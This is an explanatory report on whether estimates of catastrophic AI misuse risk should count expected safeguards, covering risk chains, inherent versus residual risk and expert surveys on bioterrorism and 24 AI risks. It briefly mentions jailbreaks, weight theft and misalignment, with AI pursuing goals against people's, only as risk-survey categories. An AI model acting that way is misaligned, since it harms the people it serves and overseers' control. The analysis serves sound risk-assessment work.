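# Whether estimates of catastrophic AI risk should count expected mitigation

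## What an estimate of catastrophic misuse risk measures

Misuse of artificial intelligence is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. The cases that governments and AI companies call catastrophic include the release of an engineered virus and attacks on the computer networks that hospitals or power grids depend on. No such catastrophe has happened so far, so estimates of how likely one is have to rely on models, comparisons with past terrorism and expert judgement.

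Regulation has raised the demand for such estimates. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the leading AI developers committed to setting thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated" (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). Most of them then wrote capability thresholds, under which a company adds certain safeguards if a model passes a certain test of dangerous skill. Murray, Quarks and colleagues point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) that because this scheme doesn't involve measuring risk, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

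An estimate of risk could fill that gap, but only if its author decides which safeguards to assume are in place. These safeguards, generally called controls, are measures that lower the chance or severity of misuse, such as a chatbot's refusal to explain a laboratory step or the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders.

### Threshold, period and unit

An estimate of catastrophic misuse risk must define the catastrophe before it can account for controls. Two American state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, uses a much higher threshold, counting an attack as an epidemic only if it causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years.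 Two forecasters who agree on every fact could still publish very different numbers because they chose different thresholds.

The threshold also has to apply to a defined quantity, such as the damage from a single incident or a year's total. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion for the annual worldwide damage from cybercrime. A threshold of $1 billion is too low to be useful for a yearly total of that size, since cybercrime causes that much damage roughly every day. SB 53 avoids the problem by counting the property damage from one incident.

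An estimate of misuse risk also needs a period. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use one year in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. A figure without a period is close to useless, because a constant annual chance of 1% comes to about 9.6% over ten years. But anything about AI misuse is unlikely to stay constant for that long. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that a model of one typical attack may not cover even a single year.

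Finally, the figure can be a probability or an expected loss, which is the average damage per year across all possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. Righetti estimates that if AI systems passed certain thresholds of biological skill and nobody added further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths per year from 2,000 to 14,000.

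Risks with the same expected harm can differ greatly in likelihood and severity. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 20,000 deaths and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of two million deaths both come to 200 expected deaths, but few people would treat them as the same danger. Srivastava (2026) notes that an expected loss can be small while a severe outcome remains possible. *R-BED*, Srivastava's proposed and so far untested procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, therefore includes a separate assessment of a severe but plausible scenario. Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably understates the total where a few extreme events cause most of the harm.

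An estimate also covers only certain scenarios, which is easy to miss. Righetti's figures cover only "lone wolves", meaning up to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, and Righetti suggests reading them as a lower bound on the biological risk. According to Jackson and colleagues, many current models may also yield lower bounds, because they cover only a selection of scenarios. Using a lower bound does little harm when comparing safeguards, but it does real harm when someone compares it with a risk limit and concludes that the risk is acceptable.

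### The chain from attempt to catastrophe

Nearly all the published models of misuse share one skeleton:

expected loss = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues apply this to each type of attack separately and add up the results. Murray and colleagues split the first factor into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes in a year. AI can raise the number of attackers by drawing in people who would not otherwise have tried, and the number of attempts by letting existing attackers work faster. To get a probability instead of a loss, one drops the last factor and counts only attacks that pass the harm threshold as successes. Multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success then gives the expected number of catastrophes per year. When that number is small, it nearly equals the probability of at least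 one.

An attacker usually has to get through several stages, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each stage, given that the attacker got through all the earlier ones.

Righetti's model of bioterrorism is the most explicit example. It multiplies six factors: the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share who could also carry out the plan in the real world, the share who would want to, the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. Most of the increase from 0.15% to 1.0% comes from the second factor. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money, and that about 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. In the scenario with AI help, the share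 of the larger group who could make the virus rises from about 1% to about 11%. This is uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from access to an AI system, and it affects the estimate so much because the group is so large.

Righetti's 90% interval for the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, nearly two orders of magnitude. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and arrived at a median of 0.6%, which is reassuringly close, although they were working with Righetti's structure. Anterola and colleagues tried the same general approach on biology and judged the evidence too limited to support a quantitative threshold. The chain is more reliable than the numbers in it, and it shows what a forecaster must judge and where a control can make a difference.

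### Where each control acts

When a model refuses a dangerous request, it lowers the attacker's chance of success by withholding uplift. The attacker can still use textbooks, search engines and colleagues. On Righetti's figures, perfect refusals by every AI system would at best bring the annual risk from 1.0% back to 0.15%, because the remaining risk does not depend on AI help.

Restricting access to a model mainly reduces the number of AI-assisted attempts at misuse. Anterola and colleagues represent this effect with a multiplier, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface and below 1 for a model that only approved customers can use. The multiplier can be above 1 for a model whose weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained system) are free to download, since users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety features. The direction of these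 effects is hardly in doubt, but their size is uncertain, and Anterola and colleagues identify the effect of release conditions as the part of their cyber model with the weakest evidence.

Refusals and customer checks depend on keeping a model's weights secure. Someone who steals the weights of a restricted model can avoid both controls, much as someone who downloads an open model can.

Companies that manufacture DNA check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous pathogen. In Righetti's model, this screening affects the third factor, the step from what a person could do in a laboratory under ideal conditions to what the same person could do while hiding the work. Some companies don't screen at all, and Righetti rates acquiring materials as only a medium obstacle. Policing affects the same factor when officers discover an illicit laboratory, and it reduces the number of attempts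 when the prospect of arrest deters people. Unlike refusals, screening and policing work against attackers who never use an AI system, so they can push the risk below what it would be without AI.

None of these five does much to reduce the harm from each successful attack. Measures that work after an attack gets through do more, such as vaccines and quarantine for a biological attack, or backups and spare capacity for a cyberattack.

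Although the factors multiply, the controls' effects can be multiplied in the same way only if the controls are independent. Srivastava shows how misleading it can be to assume independence, using an example in which one control fails 10% of the time and another 20%. If the failures are independent, both controls fail together 2% of the time. If nothing is known about how the failures relate, the joint failure rate can be anywhere from 0% to 10%. Theft of model weights, for example, disables several controls at once, which pushes that rate toward the upper end.

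A second complication is that attackers and defenders react. Srivastava notes that the probability of an attempt responds to the system and its controls, so a measurement holds only for the effort and version tested. Righetti allows for something similar by assuming that AI help would double the share of people without doctorates who try to make a virus. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current models assume a fixed defender, although in practice companies add safeguards and attackers change tactics from month to month. A forecaster who wants a figure for next year, or for the next ten years, has to decide how to treat these changes.

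### Four figures for one catastrophe

Once the threshold, the period and the unit are fixed, there are still four different numbers that a forecaster might give.

Unmitigated risk, also called inherent risk, is the risk if a named set of controls were absent. Naming the controls is essential because the meaning of "without controls" is open to dispute, and a list at least shows readers what the dispute is about. For example, Righetti's table of estimates is labelled "pre-mitigation", but the label refers only to further safeguards on AI systems. The model behind the table keeps society's other defences in place, so it still allows for people whom the police or a screening company would stop. Unmitigated risk differs from what modellers call baseline risk, which in the work of Murray and colleagues is the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI.

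Current-controls risk is the risk if today's controls continue and nothing is added.

Residual risk is the risk that remains with a specified set of controls in place. If those are today's controls, residual risk is the same as current-controls risk, but the set may also be one that a company or legislature has only proposed. Srivastava uses the term more strictly and credits only tested controls. When the evidence is incomplete, the procedure requires an upper bound or an explicit statement that no estimate is possible, and it prohibits assuming zero without saying so.

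The unconditional forecast is the probability that a forecaster gives to the catastrophe with everything taken into account. That includes expected mitigation: the controls the forecaster thinks will be in force, weighted by how likely each is. The first three figures each hold for one stated set of controls. The unconditional forecast is an average over all the sets that might come about:

unconditional forecast = P(C₁) × R(C₁) + P(C₂) × R(C₂) + … + P(Cₙ) × R(Cₙ)

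Here C₁ to Cₙ are the possible sets of controls, P(C) is the probability that a given set will be in force, and R(C) is the risk under it. The sets must be defined so that exactly one will be in force, which makes their probabilities add up to 100%, and each R must use the same threshold and period. The formula is then the law of total probability. It also works for expected losses if each R is an expected loss.

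An estimate of catastrophic risk can vary widely depending on which controls it assumes. Suppose a forecaster puts the annual risk of some catastrophe at 2.0% without AI-specific controls, 1.2% with today's controls and 0.4% with stronger ones. The forecaster expects the stronger controls to arrive but is not sure.

| World (invented figures) | Annual risk | Probability of this world | Contribution to the forecast |
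|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-specific controls | 2.0% | 10% | 0.20% |
| Today's controls | 1.2% | 20% | 0.24% |
| Stronger controls | 0.4% | 70% | 0.28% |
| Unconditional forecast | | | 0.72% |

Suppose a regulator has set the tolerable risk at 1% a year. The unconditional forecast of 0.72% is below that limit, but the current-controls risk of 1.2% and the unmitigated risk of 2.0% are above it. All three figures reflect the same forecaster's beliefs, so the forecaster can truthfully report a risk above or below the limit.

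Passing the 1% limit also depends heavily on a prediction about politics and corporate behaviour. If the chance of no controls stays at 10% and the forecaster moves probability from the stronger controls to today's, the forecast exceeds 1% once the stronger controls have less than a 35% chance, even if nothing changes about viruses, hackers or AI models. The 0.72% figure is an average across three worlds and is not the risk in any of them. The forecaster sees a 70% chance of a world well inside the limit and a 30% chance of one outside it. Srivastava's stricter rule would give no credit for the stronger controls, which nobody has yet built or tested, so the lowest figure the regulator could use would be 1.2%.

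A reader who sees only the 0.72% figure cannot work out the beliefs behind it. Another forecaster might believe that AI-specific controls make no difference and that the risk is 0.72% in all three worlds. The two would publish the same forecast, even though the first believes that the risk without those controls is almost three times the published figure. This raises the questions of which figure a forecaster should publish and what a reader may infer from it.

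## Whether risk without controls can be defined

Of the four figures a forecaster might give, unmitigated risk seems the least well founded, because nobody has observed a world without controls. Risk managers, who call it inherent risk, have long argued about the same problem, and some think the concept is useless. If they are right, nobody can say how much controls reduce risk, because there is no baseline to compare against.

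### Inherent and residual risk before AI

Auditors draw the distinction most neatly. They look for misstatements, whether from error or fraud, that are large enough to matter to someone who relies on a company's accounts. *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), divides the risk of such a misstatement into two components. Inherent risk is the susceptibility of an item in the accounts to misstatement "before consideration of any related controls". Control risk is the risk that the company's own checks will neither prevent the misstatement nor catch it in time. A shop's takings have a high inherent risk because cash is easy to steal, and a high control risk if only one person counts the till. ISCA's *SSA 315* (2021), the Singaporean standard, uses almost the same wording.

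The word "related" limits which controls an auditor ignores. An auditor assessing a shop's till ignores the shop's own checks on it but still assumes the country has police. The PCAOB also requires auditors to test controls before rating control risk below the maximum.

People use the terms more loosely outside auditing. The State of Tennessee's *Inherent vs. Residual Risk* compares controls to a filter, inherent risk to the water above it, and residual risk to the smaller pool that gets through. ISO 31000, the main international standard on risk management, doesn't use the term "inherent risk", as Protecht's *Inherent Risk* and Risktec's *Inherently Confusing* point out. The standard defines a control very broadly, as a measure that maintains or modifies risk. ERA's *Control*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces a note that extends this to any "process,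 policy, device, practice, or other conditions and/or actions" with that effect.

Risktec adds that industries define inherent risk differently. Some define it as the risk with existing controls in place and keep "residual" for the risk after further improvements, so their inherent risk is the same as current-controls risk. The nuclear industry uses the clearer terms "unprotected" and "unmitigated".

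*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce the likelihood or severity of whatever they couldn't eliminate. A named risk owner either accepts the residual risk or pays to reduce it further. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standards call for a fresh assessment once mitigations are in place, not just planned.

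### R-BED's definitions

Srivastava adapts the terms "inherent risk" and "residual risk" to AI in the *R-BED* preprint, dated November 2026. Inherent risk is the potential for harm when an AI system has the powers and exposure its operator intends, without counting any deployment controls. A deployment control is a mechanism outside the model's own judgement that limits what the system can do or how far an effect spreads, or helps people notice and stop harm sooner. Residual risk counts only tested controls and applies to one specified configuration of the system.

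Inherent risk in this scheme is a judgement about how bad the consequences could be, rather than a probability, and is used to classify systems. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, stricter rules apply, and good controls never lower the classification. A forecaster who wanted to express unmitigated risk as a percentage would still have to estimate how often people would try to cause such harm and how often they would succeed.

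Srivastava grades the evidence for each control on four levels: (1) the control exists, (2) someone has reviewed its design, (3) tests have measured its effect against a threshold set in advance, and (4) an independent party has verified those tests. A control against a high-consequence harm receives credit only if it reaches at least the third level.

Measuring how well a control works can take a lot of testing. If a safeguard stops all of 29 attacks, a tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than 10% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, failures lead to harm in 12 of 40 trials with a control off and in 1 of 80 with it on. The estimate from the raw rates is that the control prevents about 96% of the harm. The estimate falls to 59% if one uses the low end of the confidence interval for the rate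 without the control and the high end for the rate with it.

An unconditional forecast, by contrast, uses best guesses even for controls that don't exist yet. Suppose the annual risk of some catastrophe is 2.0% without AI-specific controls. A company's engineers believe its filter removes 80% of the risk, but their tests support only 50%. A legislature has promised a law that would halve the remaining risk and has a 60% chance of passing. Under Srivastava's rules, the residual risk is 1.0%, because the filter counts as a 50% reduction and the law doesn't count. A forecaster who shares the engineers' belief and includes the law's 60% chance of passing arrives at 0.28%.

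Most of that gap comes from the burden of proof rather than expected mitigation, since the forecast would be 0.4% even without the promised law. The forecast can also be higher than the residual risk. Residual risk applies to a tested configuration until the evidence expires, whereas a forecaster who expects the company to drop the filter next year has to count that too.

### The objection from FAIR

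Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for quantifying organisations' cyber and operational risks. Its creator, Jack Jones, chairs the FAIR Institute, whose blog has published several criticisms of the standard definition of inherent risk.

The FAIR Institute's *Using the FAIR Model to Measure Inherent Risk* argues that if "in the absence of controls" is taken literally, almost any activity becomes high-risk, which makes inherent risk useless for ranking activities. A financial firm might believe that its staff cafeteria has a lower inherent risk than its treasury, but without controls the cafeteria would have no sanitation, no food preservation and no checks on who works in the kitchen, so people could die. The post also reports that when people who use the concept are asked to describe the uncontrolled environment they have in mind, they always include many controls, such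 as hiring rules, governance and technology.

The ambiguity carries over into residual risk. A manager who scores inherent risk at 8 and subtracts 4 for controls gets a residual risk of 4, but the subtraction means little if nobody knows which controls the manager assumed were absent when scoring inherent risk. Jones, in *A Solution for Measuring Inherent Risk*, summarises the argument that no real situation has ever been free of controls, so any measurement of that state is unreliable, as is any residual risk derived from it. Paladin Risk's *The Inherent Risk Fallacy* makes much the same complaint.

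The objection applies fully to AI misuse. A world with no controls on engineered viruses would have no police, no locks on laboratories and no public health service. The danger would presumably be enormous with or without AI, so a regulator would learn very little about AI safeguards from an estimate of it.

Jones does suggest a way to keep the standard definition. For ransomware, where criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment, the analyst treats an attack within twelve months as certain and multiplies that probability of 1 by the worst possible loss. For a company with no backups and no paper records, that loss is the value of the whole company. Jones concedes that many scenarios will then produce the same figure, and offers the sum of the worst-case losses in a FAIR analysis as an alternative. Neither version helps much with catastrophes. Jones drops the assumption of certainty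 for events with a low natural frequency, such as earthquakes and large meteor strikes, but bioterrorism has no natural frequency, because how often people attempt it depends partly on the controls.

### Removing a named list of controls

The FAIR Institute's post gives a better definition of inherent risk, as the risk when key controls fail rather than the risk with no controls. The analyst starts with current risk, identifies the controls that most limit the frequency or size of losses, and reruns the analysis without them. Causal Capital's *Inherent vs residual exposure* (2012) similarly argues that analysts who reject the concept of inherent risk can model how it interacts with residual risk without asking staff to imagine every control failing at once.

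Listing the controls that an estimate excludes deals with the problem of definition, but whether anyone can measure the resulting risk depends on which controls are listed. A company can switch off a filter in a test environment and count how many more dangerous requests get through, but nobody can remove the police, so an estimate without them has to rely on judgement or on comparisons between places and periods. Every estimate of a catastrophe that hasn't happened shares this weakness. The FAIR objection shows that "without controls" is an incomplete description, but not that a fully described world has no risk if nobody has observed it.

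The analyst also has to specify whether the controls are removed one at a time or together. Suppose two independent controls each stop 90% of attacks, and the annual risk with both in place is 0.1%. Removing either one raises the risk to 1%, and removing both raises it to 10%. Someone who removed them one at a time and added the two increases to the original 0.1% would estimate the risk without either at 1.9% instead of 10%.

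### Hard cases

Laws against murder are controls under the ISO definition, and they presumably prevent some attacks. They aren't deployment controls in Srivastava's sense, because they act on people in general rather than on a particular AI system. An estimate meant to guide decisions about AI should keep them in every scenario, since nobody is deciding whether to repeal them. Righetti's "pre-mitigation" figures for bioterrorism already do this. But an estimate meant to show what AI regulation achieves should include a scenario without any law that makes AI companies check their customers.

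It is less clear whether the difficulty of laboratory work counts as a control. Growing a virus takes practical skill that is hard to learn from a manual, and this probably prevents more attacks than many deliberate safeguards do. ISO's definition of a control seems to cover this difficulty with the phrase "other conditions", but it also calls a control a "measure", and nobody made virology hard on purpose. Treating the difficulty as a control would also spoil the estimate, because the world without controls would then be one in which anybody could make a virus, and AI could add nothing to the danger. It is better to treat the difficulty as a background condition that AI may erode. Deliberate obstacles, such as restrictions on buying materials or a decision not to publish a method, are still controls.

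Experts disagree about whether a refusal trained into the model counts as a control. Product-safety engineers prefer inherently safe design to guards and protective devices, and rank information for users last. Ziosi and colleagues explain that this ranking assumes a safe design is likely to stay effective, while guards can fail and users can ignore instructions. They class fine-tuning, the additional training that teaches a model how to behave, as a model-level mitigation, and Feakins and colleagues likewise treat training on human feedback as risk reduction. Srivastava holds that a trained refusal isn't a deployment control because it depends on the model's own judgement.

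The definition of a control can change the measured risk. An evaluator who switched off every deployment control in Srivastava's sense would still be testing a model that refuses dangerous requests. Another evaluator, who removed every mitigation that Ziosi and colleagues recognise, would need a version of the model without the refusal training and would probably measure a higher risk. Both could call their result the risk without controls. Removing dangerous material from the training data raises the same difficulty, and the comparison is more expensive because it requires a second model trained on the unfiltered data. The practical solution is to name refusal training, data filtering and external filters separately on the list.

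Defences built with AI can determine whether a system increases or reduces expected losses. Srivastava defines incremental loss as the loss with the system minus the loss in a stated baseline, and notes that it can be negative. A model that helps criminals find flaws in software also helps companies repair them, so total damage might be lower with the model than without it. If those defences are removed along with other controls, the unmitigated scenario has AI for attackers and none for defenders. That scenario is easy to describe but unlikely, since both sides often use the same model. Estimating the loss in that scenario could help determine how much depends on the defenders, but the danger AI adds is better measured by comparing a world where both sides have AI with one where neither does.

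A control that someone has promised but not deployed doesn't reach the lowest rung of Srivastava's ladder, so it counts in a forecast but not in residual risk. Current-controls risk is less clear. If a legislature has passed a law that takes effect next January, "nothing is added" could mean that the law starts on schedule or that things stay as they are today. Both readings are defensible, but they might produce quite different numbers over ten years, so the forecaster has to give a cut-off date and say whether enacted laws count.

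The named list is hardest to apply when attackers try less often because controls exist. FAIR can account for this effect because it assigns controls, including deterrents, to either the frequency or the size of losses, as the FAIR Institute's *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds* describes. It is harder to work out how attackers would respond if a control were removed. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt an attack and each has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, for an annual risk of 0.2%. Without a particular safeguard, the chance per attempt would be 0.05%. The annual risk would then rise to 1.0% if there were still 20 attempts, or to about 3% if the easier target attracted 60 groups.

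A test with the safeguard switched off measures only the change in an attack's chance of success. It misses the 40 groups that never tried, so it can make a deterrent look much weaker than it is. It can also overstate a safeguard's effect if attackers turned away by one company move to another company's model. An estimate of unmitigated risk should therefore include how attackers would respond, even if the forecaster can only make a rough guess. A figure that holds the number of attempts fixed measures how well the safeguard blocks attacks, and its author should label it that way.

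### Two meanings of "all things considered"

People often call an unconditional forecast, which takes future controls into account, an "all things considered" estimate. Forecasters also use the phrase for an estimate they have adjusted for other people's opinions. In 2024, for example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put his own estimate of the existential threat from AI above 50%, but he considered 10 to 20% plausible after accounting for others' lower estimates.

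Hinton stated no assumption about controls for either figure, and he moved from one to the other because people disagreed. It would therefore be a mistake to read the higher figure as the risk without mitigation and the lower one as the risk with it. Both figures concern the threat from AI as a whole, not misuse alone.

A forecaster can adjust a risk estimate for expected mitigation, for colleagues' estimates, or for both. Suppose a forecaster puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at 2.0% with today's controls and 0.5% after expected mitigation, while equally well-informed colleagues say 0.4% and 0.1%. Giving both sides equal weight produces 1.2% and 0.3%. The forecaster could honestly report 2.0%, 0.5%, 1.2% or 0.3%, and someone who hears only that the estimate fell from 2.0% to 0.5% can't tell which adjustment caused the drop.

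The forecaster can also mix up the two adjustments when averaging estimates. If the forecaster averages a personal figure of 2.0%, based on today's controls, with the colleagues' 0.1%, which includes expected mitigation, the resulting 1.05% isn't a pooled estimate for either set of assumptions. The same thing can happen whenever someone defers to published estimates without checking which controls those estimates are based on.

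## How far expert estimates move when mitigation is assumed

In two recent studies, one on epidemics and one on 24 kinds of AI risk, experts estimated the risk of the same catastrophes under different assumptions about controls. The experts had to guess how much AI helps a novice when companies switch off their safety filters, but a laboratory trial from the same period measured it.

### Epidemic risk with and without safeguards

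The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the epidemic study. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

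The respondents then answered the question again for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a certain level of skill. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% for the scenario in which an AI system tested in early 2026 equals the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

The experts considered controls in a different set of scenarios. They first imagined that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and their median estimate was 1.25%. They then added several measures. The weights of the most capable models would have to stay closed, companies would protect those models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse), and the major economies would make DNA manufacturers screen both customers and orders. With these measures, the median fell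 to 0.4%.

The package of controls lowers the estimate by 68%. It removes 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the 0.3% baseline, or about 89%. The second figure makes the controls look more effective, but it is the better measure of how much of AI's contribution they would cancel.

The experts' 0.4% is a reduction from 1.25%. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the 0.3%, the 1.5% and the 0.4% but not the 1.25%, so a reader might think the experts expected controls to bring 1.5% down to 0.4%. The 1.5% is for the virology-test scenario, and the experts never estimated the effect of the package in that scenario. If the package cut the risk by the same 68% there, the result would be about 0.5%, but that is an extrapolation.

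### Which figure became the forecast

The virology-test scenario has already happened. After the survey, FRI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare AI models with teams of virologists. They found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a top team in April 2025. Most respondents had expected this to happen after 2030.

By the experts' own answers, the forecast should then have risen to 1.5%. The 0.3% was an average over worlds where AI passed the test by early 2026 and worlds where it didn't. An expert who gave both figures can't have thought AI had more than a 20% chance of passing by then, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The published figures are group medians, so this arithmetic holds for an individual with those answers and only roughly for the group. The 0.3% was therefore mostly a forecast for a world with weaker AI than existed when FRI published it.

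But in a second FRI survey, the median forecast was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes this survey, which began after the o3 result was public and covered 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The event they forecast was slightly broader than in the first survey, since an outbreak that caused $1 trillion in damage also counted.

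There are several possible reasons. The second panel had different members, who may never have thought the virology test mattered much. Some may have decided that a test AI passed so early was a poor guide to what a terrorist could do. Others may have expected companies and governments to respond to the new capability. The published medians don't show which of these explanations are right, and only the last involves mitigation. Someone who cites 1.5% as experts' current estimate is applying the first panel's conditional answer to a world that has changed in other ways too.

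### What the 0.3% assumes about controls

The 0.3% that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) calls a baseline appears to include whatever controls each expert expected to be in force in 2028, although "baseline" sounds like a figure without mitigation. A chart in FRI's post about the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, labels the figure as the risk "unconditionally", and the post lists no controls that respondents were supposed to assume. One expert may have expected compulsory DNA screening by 2028 and another may have expected none.

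The 1.25% estimate has the same problem. It is conditional on what AI can do, but an expert who thinks governments would react to such a capability will already have allowed for some reaction. Suppose an expert who gave 1.25% and 0.4% thought there was a 50% chance that the package would be in force anyway. The risk without the package would then have to be 2.1%, since 1.25% is the average of 2.1% and 0.4%. For this expert, the package would remove 81% of the risk, compared with 68% if calculated from the published figures.

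Only part of the package exists today. Companies run safeguards against biological misuse and look for weaknesses in them. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites a "Bio Bug Bounty" that OpenAI announced this year for its GPT-5.5 model. But only some companies keep their model weights closed. Meta and DeepSeek have released the weights of large models for anyone to download.

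Compulsory DNA screening also seems to be missing, at least in the United States. The same paper cites a 2026 open letter supporting mandatory screening and record-keeping, which suggests that the law did not already require them. Harvard's Belfer Center also recommends that the US require companies to screen every order longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence), including private orders, and to report customers who fail a legitimacy check.

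So the 0.4% isn't an estimate of the risk under current controls, even for a world where AI has the assumed capability. The experts' answers suggest that if half of all non-experts could make influenza with AI's help and controls stayed as they are, the risk would be above 0.4%, but not by how much.

The estimate with the package, 0.4%, is still higher than the 0.3% baseline. DNA screening can also stop attackers who don't use AI, so a forecaster who thought it very effective could have gone below the baseline. The experts may have expected some attackers to get around the package, for example by using models already downloaded. Or they may have already assumed a good deal of screening in the 0.3%, which left less for the package to add.

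All of these numbers are experts' beliefs about what controls would do. Nobody has compared how often AI-assisted epidemics occur with and without screening, because no AI-enabled biological attack has happened, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out. The estimates may also include effects beyond those of the controls, since an expert who imagines governments passing a screening law may also imagine them being more careful in general.

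Righetti's model of lone attackers gives some support for the rough size of the increase. In that model, AI help raises the annual risk roughly sixfold, and the FRI experts' increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is fivefold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Righetti is also a leading author on the FRI study, and the model and the study use different thresholds and sets of attackers.

### Twenty-four risks in two scenarios

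The other study was much broader and much less detailed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of those experts, 214 completed the three rounds.

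For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further mitigations aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

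Business as usual is therefore close to current-controls risk, not unmitigated risk. The definition is somewhat ambiguous, because if a company already strengthens its safeguards with every new model, doing so again could count as continuing an existing practice. The pragmatic scenario corresponds to residual risk under a set of controls that nobody specified.

With mitigation assumed, the mean probability of catastrophe fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, the category that covers catastrophic misuse most directly. For misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals that conflict with people's, it fell from 17% to 9%. The table adds three other risks for which Saeri and colleagues give both figures, along with the proportional falls calculated from those figures.

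| Risk (catastrophe within five years) | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall in points | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 10 | 58% |

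Estimates for weapons and cyberattacks fell slightly more than those for misalignment in percentage points, but slightly less proportionally. Neither difference means much, because rounding alone could put the proportional fall for misalignment anywhere from about 44% to 50%, and the 95% confidence interval for the 21% figure runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The estimates therefore don't show that these experts consider misuse easier to control than misalignment, though they may well think so. People often assume it is easier, because misuse needs a human culprit whom somebody can refuse, watch or arrest. Competitive dynamics, the danger that developers racing one another release unsafe systems, had the largest proportional fall in the table.

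Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the falls as a measure of how treatable each risk is. They offer three explanations for why the highest risks fell most in percentage points: experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or a high starting figure may leave more room to fall. The study's data don't show which explanations apply. Measuring the falls proportionally reduces the third problem, but the choice between proportional and percentage-point falls also matters when someone uses the figures to rank risks.

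The team deliberately kept the pragmatic scenario vague. They worried that a more specific one, such as a share of GDP spent on mitigation, would anchor the experts on a number whose practical meaning even they wouldn't know. But this meant each expert could imagine a different set of policies. If one pictured voluntary testing by companies and another an international licensing system, averaging their estimates would combine answers to different questions.

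Another difficulty is that the experts gave probabilities only for risks within their own expertise, so 84 qualified to rate weapons and cyberattacks and 125 to rate misalignment. Specialists may be especially worried about the danger they chose to work on. The limitations section of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that its experts have no record of accurate forecasting, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than their colleagues, and that earlier research found domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. It also notes that the survey never asked which mitigations would work.

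Mean severity fell for all 24 risks, from cyberattacks to environmental harm, and by similar amounts, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale. This uniformity could mean that sensible policy helps with every risk, or that people lower their ratings by a customary amount when a scenario has "mitigations" in its name. If the experts had imagined specific controls, one might expect them to have found some risks much more responsive than others.

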